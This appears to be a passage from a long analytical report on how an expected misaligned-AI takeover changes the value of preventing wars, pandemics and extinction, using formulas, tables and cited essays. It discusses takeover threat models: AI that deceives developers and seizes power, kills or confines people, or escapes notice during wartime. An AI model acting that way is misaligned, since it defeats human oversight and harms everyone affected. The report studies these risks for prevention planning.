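With T = 5, s = 0.5, L = 40 and q = 1, the gain is 25 years instead of 5. Using L = 40 slightly overstates the gain, because someone with 40 years left at the time of the war would have only 35 left at the takeover unless medicine improved. With L = 35, the gain is 22.5 years.

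| After the takeover (T = 5) | s | L | q | Years gained per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | 0 | – | – | 5 |
| Few survive, with ordinary lives | 0.09 | 40 | 1 | 8.6 |
| Half survive, with lives half as good | 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Half survive, with ordinary lives | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | 25 |
| One in a hundred survives, with a very long life | 0.01 | 1,400 | 1 | 19 |
| Half survive, with very long lives | 0.5 | 1,400 | 1 | 705 |
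| Half survive, with lives as bad as ordinary lives are good | 0.5 | 40 | −1 | −15 |

The second row uses the sceptical reader's 15%. Even then, prevention is worth about 70% more than if nobody survived.

These differences are large enough to change whether Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme is worth its cost. With life-years valued at $100,000, a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points and a takeover five years after the averted catastrophe, the programme is worth $233 billion if the takeover kills everyone. It is worth about $1.2 trillion if each death averted saves 25 years of life, and it roughly breaks even at 8.6 years. If the cut in risk is only 0.1 points, the programme is worth less than it costs even at 25 years per death averted, at $233 billion.

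Public health measures are also worth more if people survive a takeover. In the earlier comparison with bed nets, a takeover 15 years from now raised the cost of a life-year to $440 for nets and $780 for the nuclear measures. If half of people survive the takeover and then live out a normal lifespan, those costs fall to about $160 and $170. The cost falls further for the nuclear measures because they save lives later. As before, the nuclear figures assume that the measures would cut the risk of nuclear war by a tenth.

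The date of the takeover matters less, too. If a catastrophe that would kill everyone has a yearly risk h, removing the risk until the takeover saves each person about

hT²/2 + hT·s·q·L

years, where T now runs from today. The second part is the chance that the catastrophe would have come first, multiplied by the years a person would have had after the takeover. At a yearly risk of 0.38%, with s = 0.5, q = 1 and L = 40, this is 0.95 years if the takeover is ten years away and 0.43 if it is five years away. Halving the time to takeover now roughly halves the benefit instead of cutting it to a quarter. Slow measures also lose less of their value, provided they are ready before the takeover.

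### Very long lives

Bostrom got his figure of 1,400 years by assuming that superintelligence goes well. An AI that barely cares about people might not bother to cure ageing, but *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that it probably would, because any AI that had already set aside resources for people could run their part of the world extremely well with few additional resources. People would lack power and couldn't grow beyond their allotted share, but they wouldn't need to be poor or ill.

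Even a small chance of surviving the takeover dominates the calculation. At s = 0.01, the years after the takeover are worth 14 years in expectation, nearly three times the five years before it. Someone who gives a 99% chance that the takeover kills her should therefore still value surviving the war mainly for the years she might live after the takeover.

Discounting weakens this effect too. At Bostrom's 3% a year, the total gain is 4.4 discounted years if nobody survives the takeover, about 11 if half of people survive for 40 years, and about 17 if half survive for 1,400 years. Survival still multiplies the value of prevention, but surviving for 1,400 years is no longer vastly more valuable than surviving for 40.

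### If the AI keeps a fixed number of people

The formula assumes that saving someone from a war doesn't affect anyone else's chance of surviving the takeover. That holds if the AI spares everyone it finds, but not if it spares only a certain number of people.

*Quick Polls on AGI Doom*, an informal survey from the end of 2025, lists two takeovers that leave some people alive. In one, AI keeps around a thousand people in a space station forever. In the other, it puts a thousand in a bunker while its industry overheats the Earth, and their descendants eventually repopulate the planet. With eight billion people alive, each would have a 1 in 8 million chance of a place. For someone who would otherwise live 40 more years, that chance is worth less than three minutes of expected life. Saving her from a nuclear war or pandemic doesn't create another place, so any chance she gains comes at somebody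 else's expense.

A larger fixed number of survivors is more misleading. Suppose AI builds shelters for four billion people and lets the rest die. If a war has already killed five of the world's eight billion people, the remaining three billion all fit in the shelters. Without the war, four billion people survive the takeover. Preventing five billion war deaths therefore adds one billion survivors, so s is 0.2, not the 0.5 suggested by each person's 50% chance of getting a place. Using 0.2 instead of 0.5 reduces the gain per death averted from 25 years to 13.

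So s should measure how many more people survive the takeover for each additional person alive when it begins. This depends on why the AI spares anyone. An AI that respects existing beings would have a reason to spare each person, while one that wants specimens for research, or to sell to aliens, might need only a few thousand. Shelter space could also limit the number at first, when most of the AI's resources are still on Earth. In the long run, space is unlikely to be a limit if the AI gives people even a trillionth of the reachable universe. That share would contain hundreds of millions of stars, assuming a typical galaxy has 100 billion.

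On an impersonal view, the thousand people in the bunker matter a great deal, because their descendants could number in the billions. Preventing a pandemic that would have killed everyone protects that future, but preventing a war that would have left three billion survivors does not, since the AI would still have found a thousand people to put in the bunker. The bunker therefore makes preventing extinction much more valuable, but adds almost nothing to the value of preventing a catastrophe that leaves many survivors.

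Even extinction might not be permanent. In a discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its writer suggests that a very stingy AI could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and the contents of the internet. That might preserve something of value if value doesn't depend on which people exist, but it wouldn't help the people who had died.

### Lives worse than death

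If q is negative, each year after the takeover makes the survivor's life worse overall. With T = 5, s = 0.5 and L = 40, saving someone from the war does her more harm than good in expectation if the average q is below −0.25. With L = 1,400, the threshold is −0.007, because even slightly bad years after the takeover would outweigh five good years before it if there were enough of them.

This calculation depends only on the average q across survivors. If nine in ten survivors have ordinary lives and one in ten has a life as bad as an ordinary life is good, the average q is 0.8, and the gain is still 21 years.

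An AI that leaves people alive might still make them suffer. People treat farm animals terribly without hating them, because they want their meat, milk and eggs. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a mature superintelligence would have no such use for people. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to harm people, though he mentions threats as one possible reason. An AI might hurt people, or be paid to hurt them, to put pressure on someone who cares about them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a less deliberate route to suffering, in which an AI gives people whatever they ask for and so fills the world with spite and revenge.

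Greenblatt counts certain fates as death even when a body or mind goes on, including drastic changes that people didn't agree to, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. Someone who combines his 50% with a q lowered to account for brain rewiring counts the same harm twice. But some of the fates he counts as death might be worse than death, which has a value of zero in the formula. If one person in 20 lived 40 years in that condition, with q at −1, the gain from prevention would fall from 25 years to 23.

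He doesn't count brain scans as death if people consent to them or would accept them after thinking it over. Anyone who believes a scan produces only a copy should use a lower s.

The possibility of a negative q is a weak reason to let a war happen. That argument requires confidence that suffering would be common or extreme after a takeover, and nobody has good evidence for that. The war would also cause terrible suffering. The people it killed would lose any say in whether an uncertain future was worth facing, and most people go on living despite some risk that their lives will become very bad.

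### Whether the disagreement matters

Greenblatt says moderate disagreements about his estimate shouldn't change most decisions. He thinks that, on typical views, people should act in much the same way whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people. Christiano says something similar about his own concern with AI risk. Both also care about humanity's long-term future, which a takeover would damage even if everyone survived.

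That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover, but less convincing for someone deciding whether to prevent a war or a pandemic beforehand. For someone who is sure that a takeover is coming, with T = 5, L = 40 and q = 1, saving a person is worth 35 years if the takeover kills 25% of people and 9 years if it kills 90%, nearly a fourfold difference.

The difference shrinks if a takeover is not certain. Suppose people would live another 40 years without a takeover, and the chance of one is 30%. Saving a person adds an average of 38.5 years of life under the lower death toll, about a quarter more than the 30.7 under the higher one. If the chance of a takeover is 90%, the figures are 35.5 and 12.1.

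The takeover's death toll also affects how preventing war compares with AI safety for people now alive. If the takeover kills everyone, preventing the war gives each person it saves 5 more years, while preventing the takeover gives everyone then alive another 40. If half survive the takeover and live ordinary lives, preventing the war gives 25 years on average and preventing the takeover gives 20. AI safety may still be the better investment, because a takeover affects everyone alive and may also harm later generations. But as Shulman points out in his exchange with Soares, most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies.

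## If a future run by misaligned AI has value of its own

Anyone who takes an impersonal view must also care about distant galaxies. If an AI takeover is coming, humanity will lose them whether or not a pandemic kills everyone first.

But what comes next is different in the two cases. If a pandemic kills everyone before advanced AI exists, the Earth has neither people nor AI. After a takeover, AI systems might settle other star systems and last for millions of years. If that has any value, good or bad, preventing the pandemic makes it possible. In a takeover world where nobody survives the takeover, preventing extinction therefore gains

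T years for everyone alive + V(AI future) − V(no human or AI future)

where V is the value of everything after the date of the takeover. The takeover argument counts the first term and assumes that the other two are equal.

### How little the AI future would have to be worth

Suppose for now that nothing valuable ever happens on or near an Earth without people or AI, so the last term is zero. For the value of a good human future, we can use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption of a population of ten billion for a million years, or 10^16 life-years. This is a conservative figure because it leaves out any life beyond the Earth. The table uses the total view, the impersonal view on which the value of a future is the sum of the value of all the lives in it. With eight billion people and T = 5, the life-years saved total 40 billion.

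| V(AI future), as a share of a good human future | In life-years | Gain from preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 trillion | about 100 trillion |
| 0 | 0 | 40 billion |
| −1% | −100 trillion | about −100 trillion |

An AI future worth 1% as much as a good human future is worth 2,500 times as much as the five years before the takeover. If the AI future is bad by the same amount, preventing extinction does 2,500 times as much harm as those five years do good. The five years outweigh the AI future only if its value, positive or negative, is less than about 1/250,000 of the value of a good human future.

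The AI civilisation wouldn't have to last very long to match the value of the five years. If each year of it were worth a hundredth as much as a year of life for ten billion people, four centuries would be enough.

Being unsure whether the AI future would be good or bad doesn't bring its expected value close enough to zero either. Someone who gives a 55% chance to the first row and a 45% chance to the last should expect a gain of 10 trillion life-years, still 250 times the years saved. Prevention adds only T years if the good and bad possibilities cancel almost perfectly, which would be a strange coincidence.

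Some takeovers might leave no AI civilisation. An AI could destroy humanity but be unable to survive without it, because killing people might take mostly intellectual work, while running power stations and chip factories without them would take capable robots. If that happened in half of all takeovers, every figure for the AI future would halve. This hardly matters when the figures are thousands of times larger than the years saved.

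### Whether misaligned AI would create anything good

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an earlier essay by Barnett, argues that on a total view a future after an AI takeover may be about as good as one under human control. A misaligned AI could still have a worthwhile life, and satisfying its wishes could still have value even if they look arbitrary. People enjoy getting a luxury watch, though the desire for one looks arbitrary too.

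Barnett also doubts that consciousness is rare. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so if both are conscious, evolution probably produced consciousness at least twice. Most theories of consciousness explain it by how a brain processes information, and a computer might process information in the same way. Barnett expects AI systems to pick up human ideas about what is valuable, if not exact human preferences, because they learn largely from human writing.

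People aren't trying to fill the universe with happy beings either. Most of the animals they breed are for eating. Many people want to keep wild land wild, whereas an AI might cover it with data centres full of conscious minds. Barnett concludes that, on a total view, making AI share human preferences could be good, bad or neutral. If a future run by misaligned AI would be about as valuable as one run by humans, a takeover barely reduces the value of preventing extinction beforehand.

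In the discussion attached to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a critic who works on AI safety replies that nearly all the value in the far future will come from deliberate attempts to create it. Happiness that arises as a by-product of industry, or from ten billion people enjoying themselves, would use a tiny part of the available computing power, so it matters a great deal who makes those attempts. The critic expects thoughtful people to agree with one another after long reflection, but expects less agreement with AI systems, whose training might leave them with strange and very specific values. Even an AI that set out to create good experiences might, by the critic's standards, produce a hundredth as much good per unit of computing power, or less.

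Barnett answers that happiness counts the same whether someone creates it selfishly or out of kindness, so an AI that makes itself extremely happy does as much good as one that makes another AI equally happy. The critic doubts that AI systems will want experiences for themselves, since developers train them to bring about results in the world.

The two are arguing about whether an AI future is worse than a human one. Someone deciding whether to prevent a pandemic in a takeover world can no longer get the human future, so they need to know whether an AI future is better than nothing. The critic's figure of one hundredth is the 1% in the table. If there is only a 10% chance that the AI systems are conscious, and their future is worth 1% of a good one if they are, its expected value is still 250 times that of the years saved. Doubts about consciousness lower the expected value of the AI future,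 but they would have to be extreme to bring it below the value of five years of ordinary life.

### Christiano's good successors

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano asks which unaligned AIs would be "good successors". He counts an AI as one if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, the future under that AI has to be worth at least 90% as much as the future under an aligned AI.

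He distinguishes two properties that people often confuse: whether an AI is conscious, so that it matters how we treat it, and whether it wants good things. Over the long run, the second matters much more, because the AI will shape the universe according to what it wants. For example, if a single conscious AI ruled the universe and turned galaxies into paperclips, its consciousness would add only one life to a universe of paperclips.

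Christiano thinks many people are optimistic because they imagine AI systems as our children. He finds it just as realistic to compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of some goal distantly derived from profit. That might be valuable, but it isn't obvious why. He also worries that developers will be able to make AI systems very good at seeming sympathetic, whatever they are actually like.

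His argument that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors starts from the golden rule. If we would want aliens to give our civilisation a chance, we have some reason to give theirs one. He then describes a plan that he admits is insane. People would simulate the evolution of life until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, test whether its members would make the same offer to others, and if so give them control of the real world. If every decent civilisation did this, each would in effect give up its own world and receive another's, which seems better for each of them than a 10% risk of extinction. Since a simulated civilisation couldn't tell that it was simulated, we might be in such a test ourselves.

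Readers objected that predicting how aliens would behave might be about as hard as aligning an AI. A larger problem here is that nobody is building AI this way. The argument gives a reason to think that an unaligned future needn't be worthless, but it offers little reassurance about an AI that seized power after a company trained it to write software. Christiano prefers aligned AI even to an AI that would probably be a good successor, because aligned AI would let people take their time before deciding anything irreversible.

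When pressed for a number, he guessed that an unaligned AI acting on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. He added that more thought could move the figure to zero or to above 90%.

A takeover is also evidence about the AI's values. Developers train their systems not to deceive people or seize power, so if an AI does both, the training failed to control its goals. An AI willing to lie, steal and kill is more likely to succeed in taking over. So the AI systems that take over are probably worse than the average misaligned AI, and someone who would value a future run by the average one at 25% should value a future run by these at less.

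A person can think an AI takeover would be the worst thing that ever happened and still think the future after it would be slightly better than an empty planet. Valuing that future doesn't require believing that AI ought to replace us. *IABIED Book Review* describes a camp of "AI successionists", who believe that intelligence should keep increasing even if humanity dies out, and treats their view as niche.

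### When preventing extinction would do harm

An AI future could also be worse than an empty one. Many animals evolved to feel pain because it makes them avoid damage. An AI that needed vast numbers of workers, either robots or programs, might find that something like pain was the most efficient way to direct them. It could do this without being cruel if it didn't care about their suffering. Human empathy probably evolved because people depended on one another, and an AI with no rivals or equals might have nothing like it.

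How much suffering such a future would contain depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If even simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI might unintentionally run enormous numbers that do. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, there might be very little. The same uncertainty applies to happiness, so if consciousness is common, the future could matter more, but its overall value could be either positive or negative.

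The total also depends on how much weight suffering gets. An AI civilisation might have 99 happy beings for each one that suffers, all with equally intense experiences. If happiness and suffering count equally, this is a very good future. Someone who thinks suffering matters a hundred times as much as happiness would prefer that the civilisation never existed.

*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, by a team that set out to challenge the usual case for preventing extinction, found that the possibility of terrible futures made it more plausible that human extinction would be the lesser evil. The team was fairly new to the subject, and its conclusion covers futures in general, including those that people control. A takeover would remove one safeguard against such futures, because nobody would be left who cared about suffering unless the AI did.

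If V(AI future) is negative by more than the tiny margin above, preventing extinction does harm in takeover worlds. But nobody knows in advance that they live in one. If the chance of takeover is p, preventing extinction is harmful overall only if

p × (badness of the AI future) > (1 − p) × (value of a good human future)

ignoring the years saved. At a 30% chance of takeover, the AI future would have to be more than twice as bad as a good human future is good. At 90%, it would have to be about a ninth as bad. A future with a few suffering programs wouldn't qualify, though one designed around suffering might.

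Even someone who accepted those numbers would have better options than letting a pandemic happen. They could work on preventing the takeover, or on influencing what a misaligned AI does afterward. One proposal is to train AI systems not to want to settle space, and to remove that preference later if alignment succeeds. A pandemic would kill billions of people without their consent, and most pandemics that bad would still leave survivors who could build AI.

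### If somebody else would use the same resources

So far, this report has assumed that a world without people or AI has no value. That may be wrong, because intelligent life might well evolve again many millions of years after our extinction. Wiblin and Harris (2019) raise this possibility in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, where they introduce an interview about whether humanity could help whoever comes next. A virus that infected only humans would leave alive other animals from which intelligent life could evolve.

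A misaligned AI spreading out from the Earth would probably end the chance of another species building a civilisation here. Suppose that chance is 10%, and that such a species would have a 50% chance of managing its technology well enough to have a good future. V(no human or AI future) is then 5% of a good future. An AI future worth 1% would be a net loss of 4%, so preventing our extinction would do harm in takeover worlds even though the AI future had positive value. The 10% is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure. But the years saved would again be too few to affect the answer.

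The resources beyond the Earth might go to aliens. Maxime Riché, who writes about what alien civilisations imply for people concerned with the long-term future, calls the strongest version of this idea the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis. It holds that little value is lost if humanity never settles space, because others would use most of the same resources about as well. It has two parts:

- Other civilisations would take about 84% of the resources that an Earth-born civilisation would have taken.
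- They would create about 90% as much value from each unit of resources.

Multiplying the two gives roughly 75%. If others would replace 75% of the value lost to extinction, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than if they replaced none of it.

That is an average over futures with and without a takeover, and the results for the two are very different. In the more optimistic of Riché's two scenarios, humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI. If it fails, there is a 50% chance that the misaligned AI settles space, where it creates nothing of value and keeps everyone else out. Two-thirds of the space-faring civilisations that might come from Earth are therefore aligned. If an aligned civilisation has a value of 1, the average value of these space-faring civilisations is 0.67, and aliens who replace 75% of that average create 0.5.

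If humanity dies out, the total is therefore 0.5. If humanity survives and aligns its AI, the total is 1, a gain of 0.5. If AI takes over instead, the total is either 0 or 0.5, depending on whether the AI settles space, for an average of 0.25. Preventing extinction therefore lowers the total by an average of 0.25 in the takeover worlds. Averaged over the aligned and takeover worlds, preventing extinction raises the total by 0.125, a quarter of the 0.5 it would add if there were no aliens.

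Preventing extinction can still be bad if misaligned AI later takes over, even if that AI has some value. Suppose misaligned AI is worth 25% of an aligned civilisation, Christiano's guess, wherever in the universe it arises. In the model's optimistic scenario, aliens would create about 56% of an aligned civilisation's value in our share of space, more than the 25% a misaligned AI from Earth would create. In the pessimistic scenario, humanity has only a 1% chance of aligning its AI, and the model assumes that aliens fail about as often. Aliens would then create only about 20%, so preventing extinction would be slightly good. The result depends on how well aliens align their AI, and there is no evidence about that.

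### Objections to the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis

The 84% relies on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory on which an act matters not only for what it causes but also for what it is evidence of, such as what exact copies of the decision-maker are doing elsewhere. A big enough universe would contain such copies, with far more of them in regions where civilisations are common than in regions where they are rare. Someone who counts the copies' choices along with their own should therefore reason mostly as if they lived in a crowded region, where other civilisations would take whatever we left. Riché accepts that the figure doesn't hold on causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes. Most governments and foundations probably assume something like that theory when they ask what a programme would achieve.

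The 90% is a guess, as the hypothesis's own 80% confidence range of 25% to 200% shows. At 25%, others would replace about a fifth of the value lost to extinction. At 200%, they would do much better with our share of the universe than we would, and humanity's survival would be a net loss even without a takeover.

Part of the case for 90% is that we know so little about how human descendants would differ from anyone else's, so it is natural to expect them to be about average. But there are some reasons to expect differences. Aliens might not be conscious. People may be unusually compassionate, if other animals on Earth are a fair comparison. And someone who cares about particular human values, such as friendship or music, has little reason to expect aliens to share them.

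An astrobiologist who responded to the hypothesis thought it far too speculative to guide millions of dollars in donations, because we know so little about the origin of life or of consciousness. On this view, it is safer to act as if we are the only conscious life until we learn otherwise. Someone replied that distrusting a best guess about aliens doesn't justify setting their contribution to exactly zero. If the guesses are that unreliable, perhaps nobody can say whether preventing extinction is good or bad for the universe as a whole.

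Another objection is that people can influence what humanity does but not what aliens do. If humanity's future might be far better or far worse than average, and work done now can improve it, surviving keeps that opportunity open. The opportunity is mostly gone if misaligned AI takes over, so this objection supports humanity's survival in general more than survival until a takeover.

### Extinction and mass death

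All of this applies only to catastrophes that would kill everyone. If a nuclear war kills five of eight billion people and the survivors eventually build a misaligned AI, the AI future happens and the AI keeps out aliens and later species whether or not the war happens. The last two terms of the formula cancel, so the value of preventing the war is the extra years lived by the people it would have killed, plus any harm the survivors avoid.

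Mass death is also much more likely than extinction, but on a strict total view that isn't enough to make the AI future unimportant. The superforecasters thought a pandemic that kills about a tenth of humanity was 80 times as likely as one that kills everyone. Even so, if T is 5 and an AI future is worth 1% of a good one, preventing the extinction is worth about 300 times as much in expectation as preventing the smaller disaster. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the total view, or at least to doubt that it should settle the question alone.

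Other views give the AI future no weight. A person-affecting view ignores it because no one now alive gains or loses from what AI systems do after everyone is dead. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* also describes an impersonal view on which the survival of the human species matters most. On that view, a future with AI and no people is no better than an empty planet, so preventing an earlier extinction only gives the species T more years before a deadly takeover.

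## How prevention could change the takeover itself

A nuclear war would change which countries can build advanced AI, how much they trust one another and how many chip factories still work. Preventing the war could therefore change whether a takeover happens, when it happens or how many people it kills. The takeover argument leaves out these effects because it assumes the takeover is fixed.

### Two choices, four outcomes

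Suppose a nuclear war would kill five billion of the world's eight billion people. If AI takes over, it does so five years later and kills everyone still alive. If it doesn't, anyone the war doesn't kill lives another 40 years. The table shows an invented probability for each outcome and the total number of years the original eight billion people would go on to live.

| | Takeover | No takeover |
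|---|---|---|
| War | 15 billion life-years (50% chance) | 120 billion life-years (50% chance) |
| No war | 40 billion life-years (40% chance) | 320 billion life-years (60% chance) |

The takeover argument looks only at the takeover column, where preventing the war gains 25 billion life-years. But in this example the war also raises the chance of a takeover from 40% to 50%. If we assume that the war never stops a takeover, 100 possible futures divide up like this:

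- In 40, AI takes over with or without the war. Preventing the war gains 25 billion life-years.
- In 50, AI never takes over. Preventing the war gains 200 billion.
- In 10, AI takes over only if there is a war. Preventing the war gains 305 billion.

The 10 futures in which the war causes the takeover contribute 30.5 billion life-years to the average over all 100 futures, while the 40 in which the takeover happens anyway contribute only 10 billion.

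The takeover argument leaves out those 10 futures because AI never takes over in them without the war, so they aren't takeover worlds. But a future in which the war would have stopped a takeover is a takeover world, because AI does take over if there is no war. Someone who considers only takeover worlds therefore counts every case in which prevention leads to a takeover and none in which it averts one.

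A government deciding whether to try to prevent a war also can't take a later takeover as given, because its decision may affect whether the takeover happens. Someone who looks back from 2040 on a peaceful decade that ended in a takeover can say that preventing a war in 2035 gained five years, but a government can't assume this in 2030. Even a reliable forecast of a takeover in 2040 wouldn't justify the assumption, since the forecast might be right only because the forecaster expects a war that makes the takeover possible.

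### How small a change would matter

The takeover argument is strongest if a takeover five years after the war is otherwise certain. In that case, preventing the war gains 25 billion life-years. The table shows how much prevention would have to change the chance of a takeover to double or cancel that benefit.

| What people get if AI doesn't take over | Fall in takeover risk that doubles the benefit | Rise in takeover risk that cancels it |
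|---|---|---|
| 40 more years each | 9 points | 24 points |
| 1,400 more years each | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| A human future of 10^16 life-years | 0.00025 points | 0.00025 points |

The 40-year and 1,400-year rows count only people now alive. In these rows, cancelling the benefit of prevention takes a bigger change than doubling it, because a war that stopped a takeover would leave only three billion people to enjoy the result.

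On an impersonal view, a change of 1 in 400,000 in the chance of a takeover matters as much as five years of life for five billion people, assuming that the survivors of a war would eventually rebuild. Anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future should therefore worry less about the five years than about whether prevention makes a takeover more or less likely. But nobody could measure a change of 1 in 400,000, or even one a thousand times larger.

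### War and the race to build AI

The usual reason to expect war to make a takeover more likely is that frightened governments rush AI development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) starts from the old idea that shifts in power between states cause wars, and warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in an AI race. Countries have reason to race if a rival seems about to gain a huge advantage from superintelligence.

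Historical evidence supports part of this. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), Stephen Clare points out that nuclear weapons were invented during the Second World War but spread, along with the missiles and submarines that carry them, in the tense decades afterwards. Governments that expect a war take bigger risks with new weapons and find it harder to agree on limits. Clare notes that the United States and Russia reportedly held up a treaty on autonomous weapons.

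But Clare is so uncertain about the overall effect of tension that he left it out of his numerical model. Tension also leads governments to invest in defences, and a divided world may be less likely to make the same mistake everywhere. So there is good evidence that fear of war speeds up weapons development, but not that it makes an AI takeover more likely.

Smaller wars might matter too. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that aren't direct fights between great powers. They suggest that such wars could increase the danger of losing control of AI in three ways:

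- Armies in a hurry might use AI systems that nobody has tested properly.
- Governments short of officials and officers might let AI make more decisions.
- In the confusion of a war, people might not notice that an AI system was pursuing aims of its own, or might notice too late to stop it.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and don't estimate the size of the effect. Commanders generally want weapons that do what they expect, which gives them a reason to test AI carefully even in wartime. AI could also help people monitor what is happening. The danger also depends on the countries and armed groups in these wars getting very capable AI.

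The study states with more confidence that small wars make a great-power war more likely. It cites 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. If great-power wars raise takeover risk, preventing a small war could therefore lower that risk indirectly.

The effect on takeover risk also depends on how people prevent a war. An arms agreement or a crisis hotline might reduce tension, and governments could also use the hotline if an AI system escaped. Building more weapons might deter an attack just as well but make the AI race worse, particularly if the new weapons rely on AI.

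A war might also leave leaders in charge who are more ruthless than today's and who would build AI to serve worse aims. Those aims would matter most in futures without a takeover, because a misaligned AI by definition doesn't pursue its developers' aims. But such leaders could also make a takeover more likely if they took more risks or punished engineers who raised concerns. There is no direct evidence for this. For a related danger, that a great-power war leads to a permanent worldwide dictatorship, Clare roughly estimates a chance of only about 1 in 10,000 per war.

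### Biosecurity and the pressure to hurry

Preventing pandemics might help countries respond to a dangerous AI system because it gives them practice in working together. They have to share warnings quickly, trust each other's data and agree on emergency measures, and they would need to do much the same if such a system spread across borders. Officials who run a network that looks for viruses in wastewater would already know whom to call in other countries, even though the network itself can't detect an escaped AI.

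This is plausible but untested. The little evidence available concerns the failure to prevent a bad pandemic, which can damage the institutions people would need in the next emergency. A reader commenting on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that COVID-19 left the United States less able to handle another pandemic, since many people lost trust in health authorities and the authorities lost funding. If so, preventing a pandemic also protects public trust, which governments would need if they had to restrict AI quickly.

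Better biosecurity would also weaken the argument that we should rush to build aligned superintelligence to protect us from engineered pandemics. The post already rejects this argument, because AI would advance biology, including the knowledge needed to make dangerous pathogens, well before it could reliably stop anyone from using them.

According to the post, the way to shorten the period in which AI could help someone cause a pandemic is to quickly build AI powerful enough to control everything. This lowers pandemic risk but raises takeover risk, because it leaves little time to align the AI. Slower development would give researchers more time for alignment, but it would also lengthen the period of pandemic risk. Good defences against pandemics would make that period safer, and so make it easier to justify slowing down.

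In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) made an early attempt to estimate whether delaying superintelligence is worth the added risk from other catastrophes. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Toby Ord's estimates, he found that nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and other natural disasters together added only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. On these numbers, a year's delay would reduce existential risk about 300 times as much as it increased it.

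McAleese put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other dangerous new technologies at about 8% over the century, not far below Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, so delaying superintelligence still looked worthwhile. But if AI makes pandemics much more likely in the years just before superintelligence, the risk won't be spread evenly, and biosecurity in those years would do more to make the delay safe.

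The one-point figure was a guess even in 2022. McAleese assumed steady progress over 50 years, and nobody knew how useful the alignment research of the time would be for later systems.

### Whether a war could buy time

A catastrophe could also make a takeover less likely by slowing AI development. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post about a possible war over Taiwan, suggests that a collapse in US-China trade would hold back AI in both countries. Attacks on power grids could delay AI further, even without a nuclear exchange.

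The length of the delay would depend on whether the chip factories survived. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If a war destroyed nine-tenths of the world's AI chips but the doubling then continued as before, the loss would be made up in only about 20 months. A government could shorten the delay by taking chips from ordinary businesses and giving them to one AI project. A nuclear war that also destroyed the factories and their suppliers could delay AI for much longer.

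The delay would have to be long to make up for the war's harm to people now alive. In the example where takeover is certain, eight billion people would live five years each without the war, or 40 billion years in total. The three billion survivors would need more than 13 years each to match that total, so the war would have to delay the takeover by over eight years. If the war made their lives half as good, the delay would have to be nearly 22 years.

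The war looks worse if the takeover isn't certain. With just a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover without the war, the war would have to delay a takeover by almost 16 years to save as many years of life as it took, even if the survivors lived as well as before. Unless the chance of a takeover is above about 71%, even a war that ruled it out completely would take more years from people now alive than it saved. These figures assume that people would live another 40 years without a takeover.

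*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what extra time could achieve if people planned for it. Its model uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. In one scenario, a company delays each stage by no more than a year and puts its spare computing power into safety research. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from the company's services over five years.

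The scenario gains a year, and a fall of 67 points, without killing anybody. That fall is far more than the 24 points that would make up for the deaths in a war if a takeover were otherwise certain, so someone who trusts these numbers might think that even a war could be worthwhile if it bought a year. But anyone who thinks extra time would make AI much safer has a strong reason to support a deliberate slowdown, which would probably be harder to agree on after a nuclear war.

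A delay caused by war would probably also do less good. Gan stresses that time helps only if safety research uses it productively, and that nobody has measured how productive this research is. If it achieves nothing, slowing down increases the risk, because AI systems already in use have longer to cause a catastrophe. The planned delay also works partly because computing power keeps growing during it. The company can later develop AI at the original pace with a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for safety. After a nuclear war, there would be fewer chips, and many of the researchers would be dead or working for the military.

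A limited war might be especially dangerous, because it could use up the leading country's margin for safety without slowing AI much. Another reader of *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines that the United States loses its supply of chips from Taiwan and ends up with about as much computing power as China. Neither country could then stop to fix a misaligned AI without being overtaken by the other. The margin may be small even without a war, as Gan cites an estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead.

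### Recovery and the second attempt

On an impersonal view, the deaths matter less than whether humanity recovers. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a best guess of 0.05% to 2% for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. This estimate already accounts for the possibility that no major war happens. Clare puts the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10% by 2100. If nearly all the danger comes from such wars, each might have a 0.5% to 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

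Suppose a war had a 5% chance of preventing recovery. If the chance of a takeover were 40%, the war would have to lower it by about three percentage points to leave the chance of a good future unchanged. If the chance of a takeover were 90%, half a point would be enough, because a good future would already be unlikely and the risk of collapse would reduce its chance by less. So people who are pessimistic about AI and mainly concerned with the distant future can't dismiss the idea that a war might help based on the risk of collapse alone, and also need to consider what the survivors would do.

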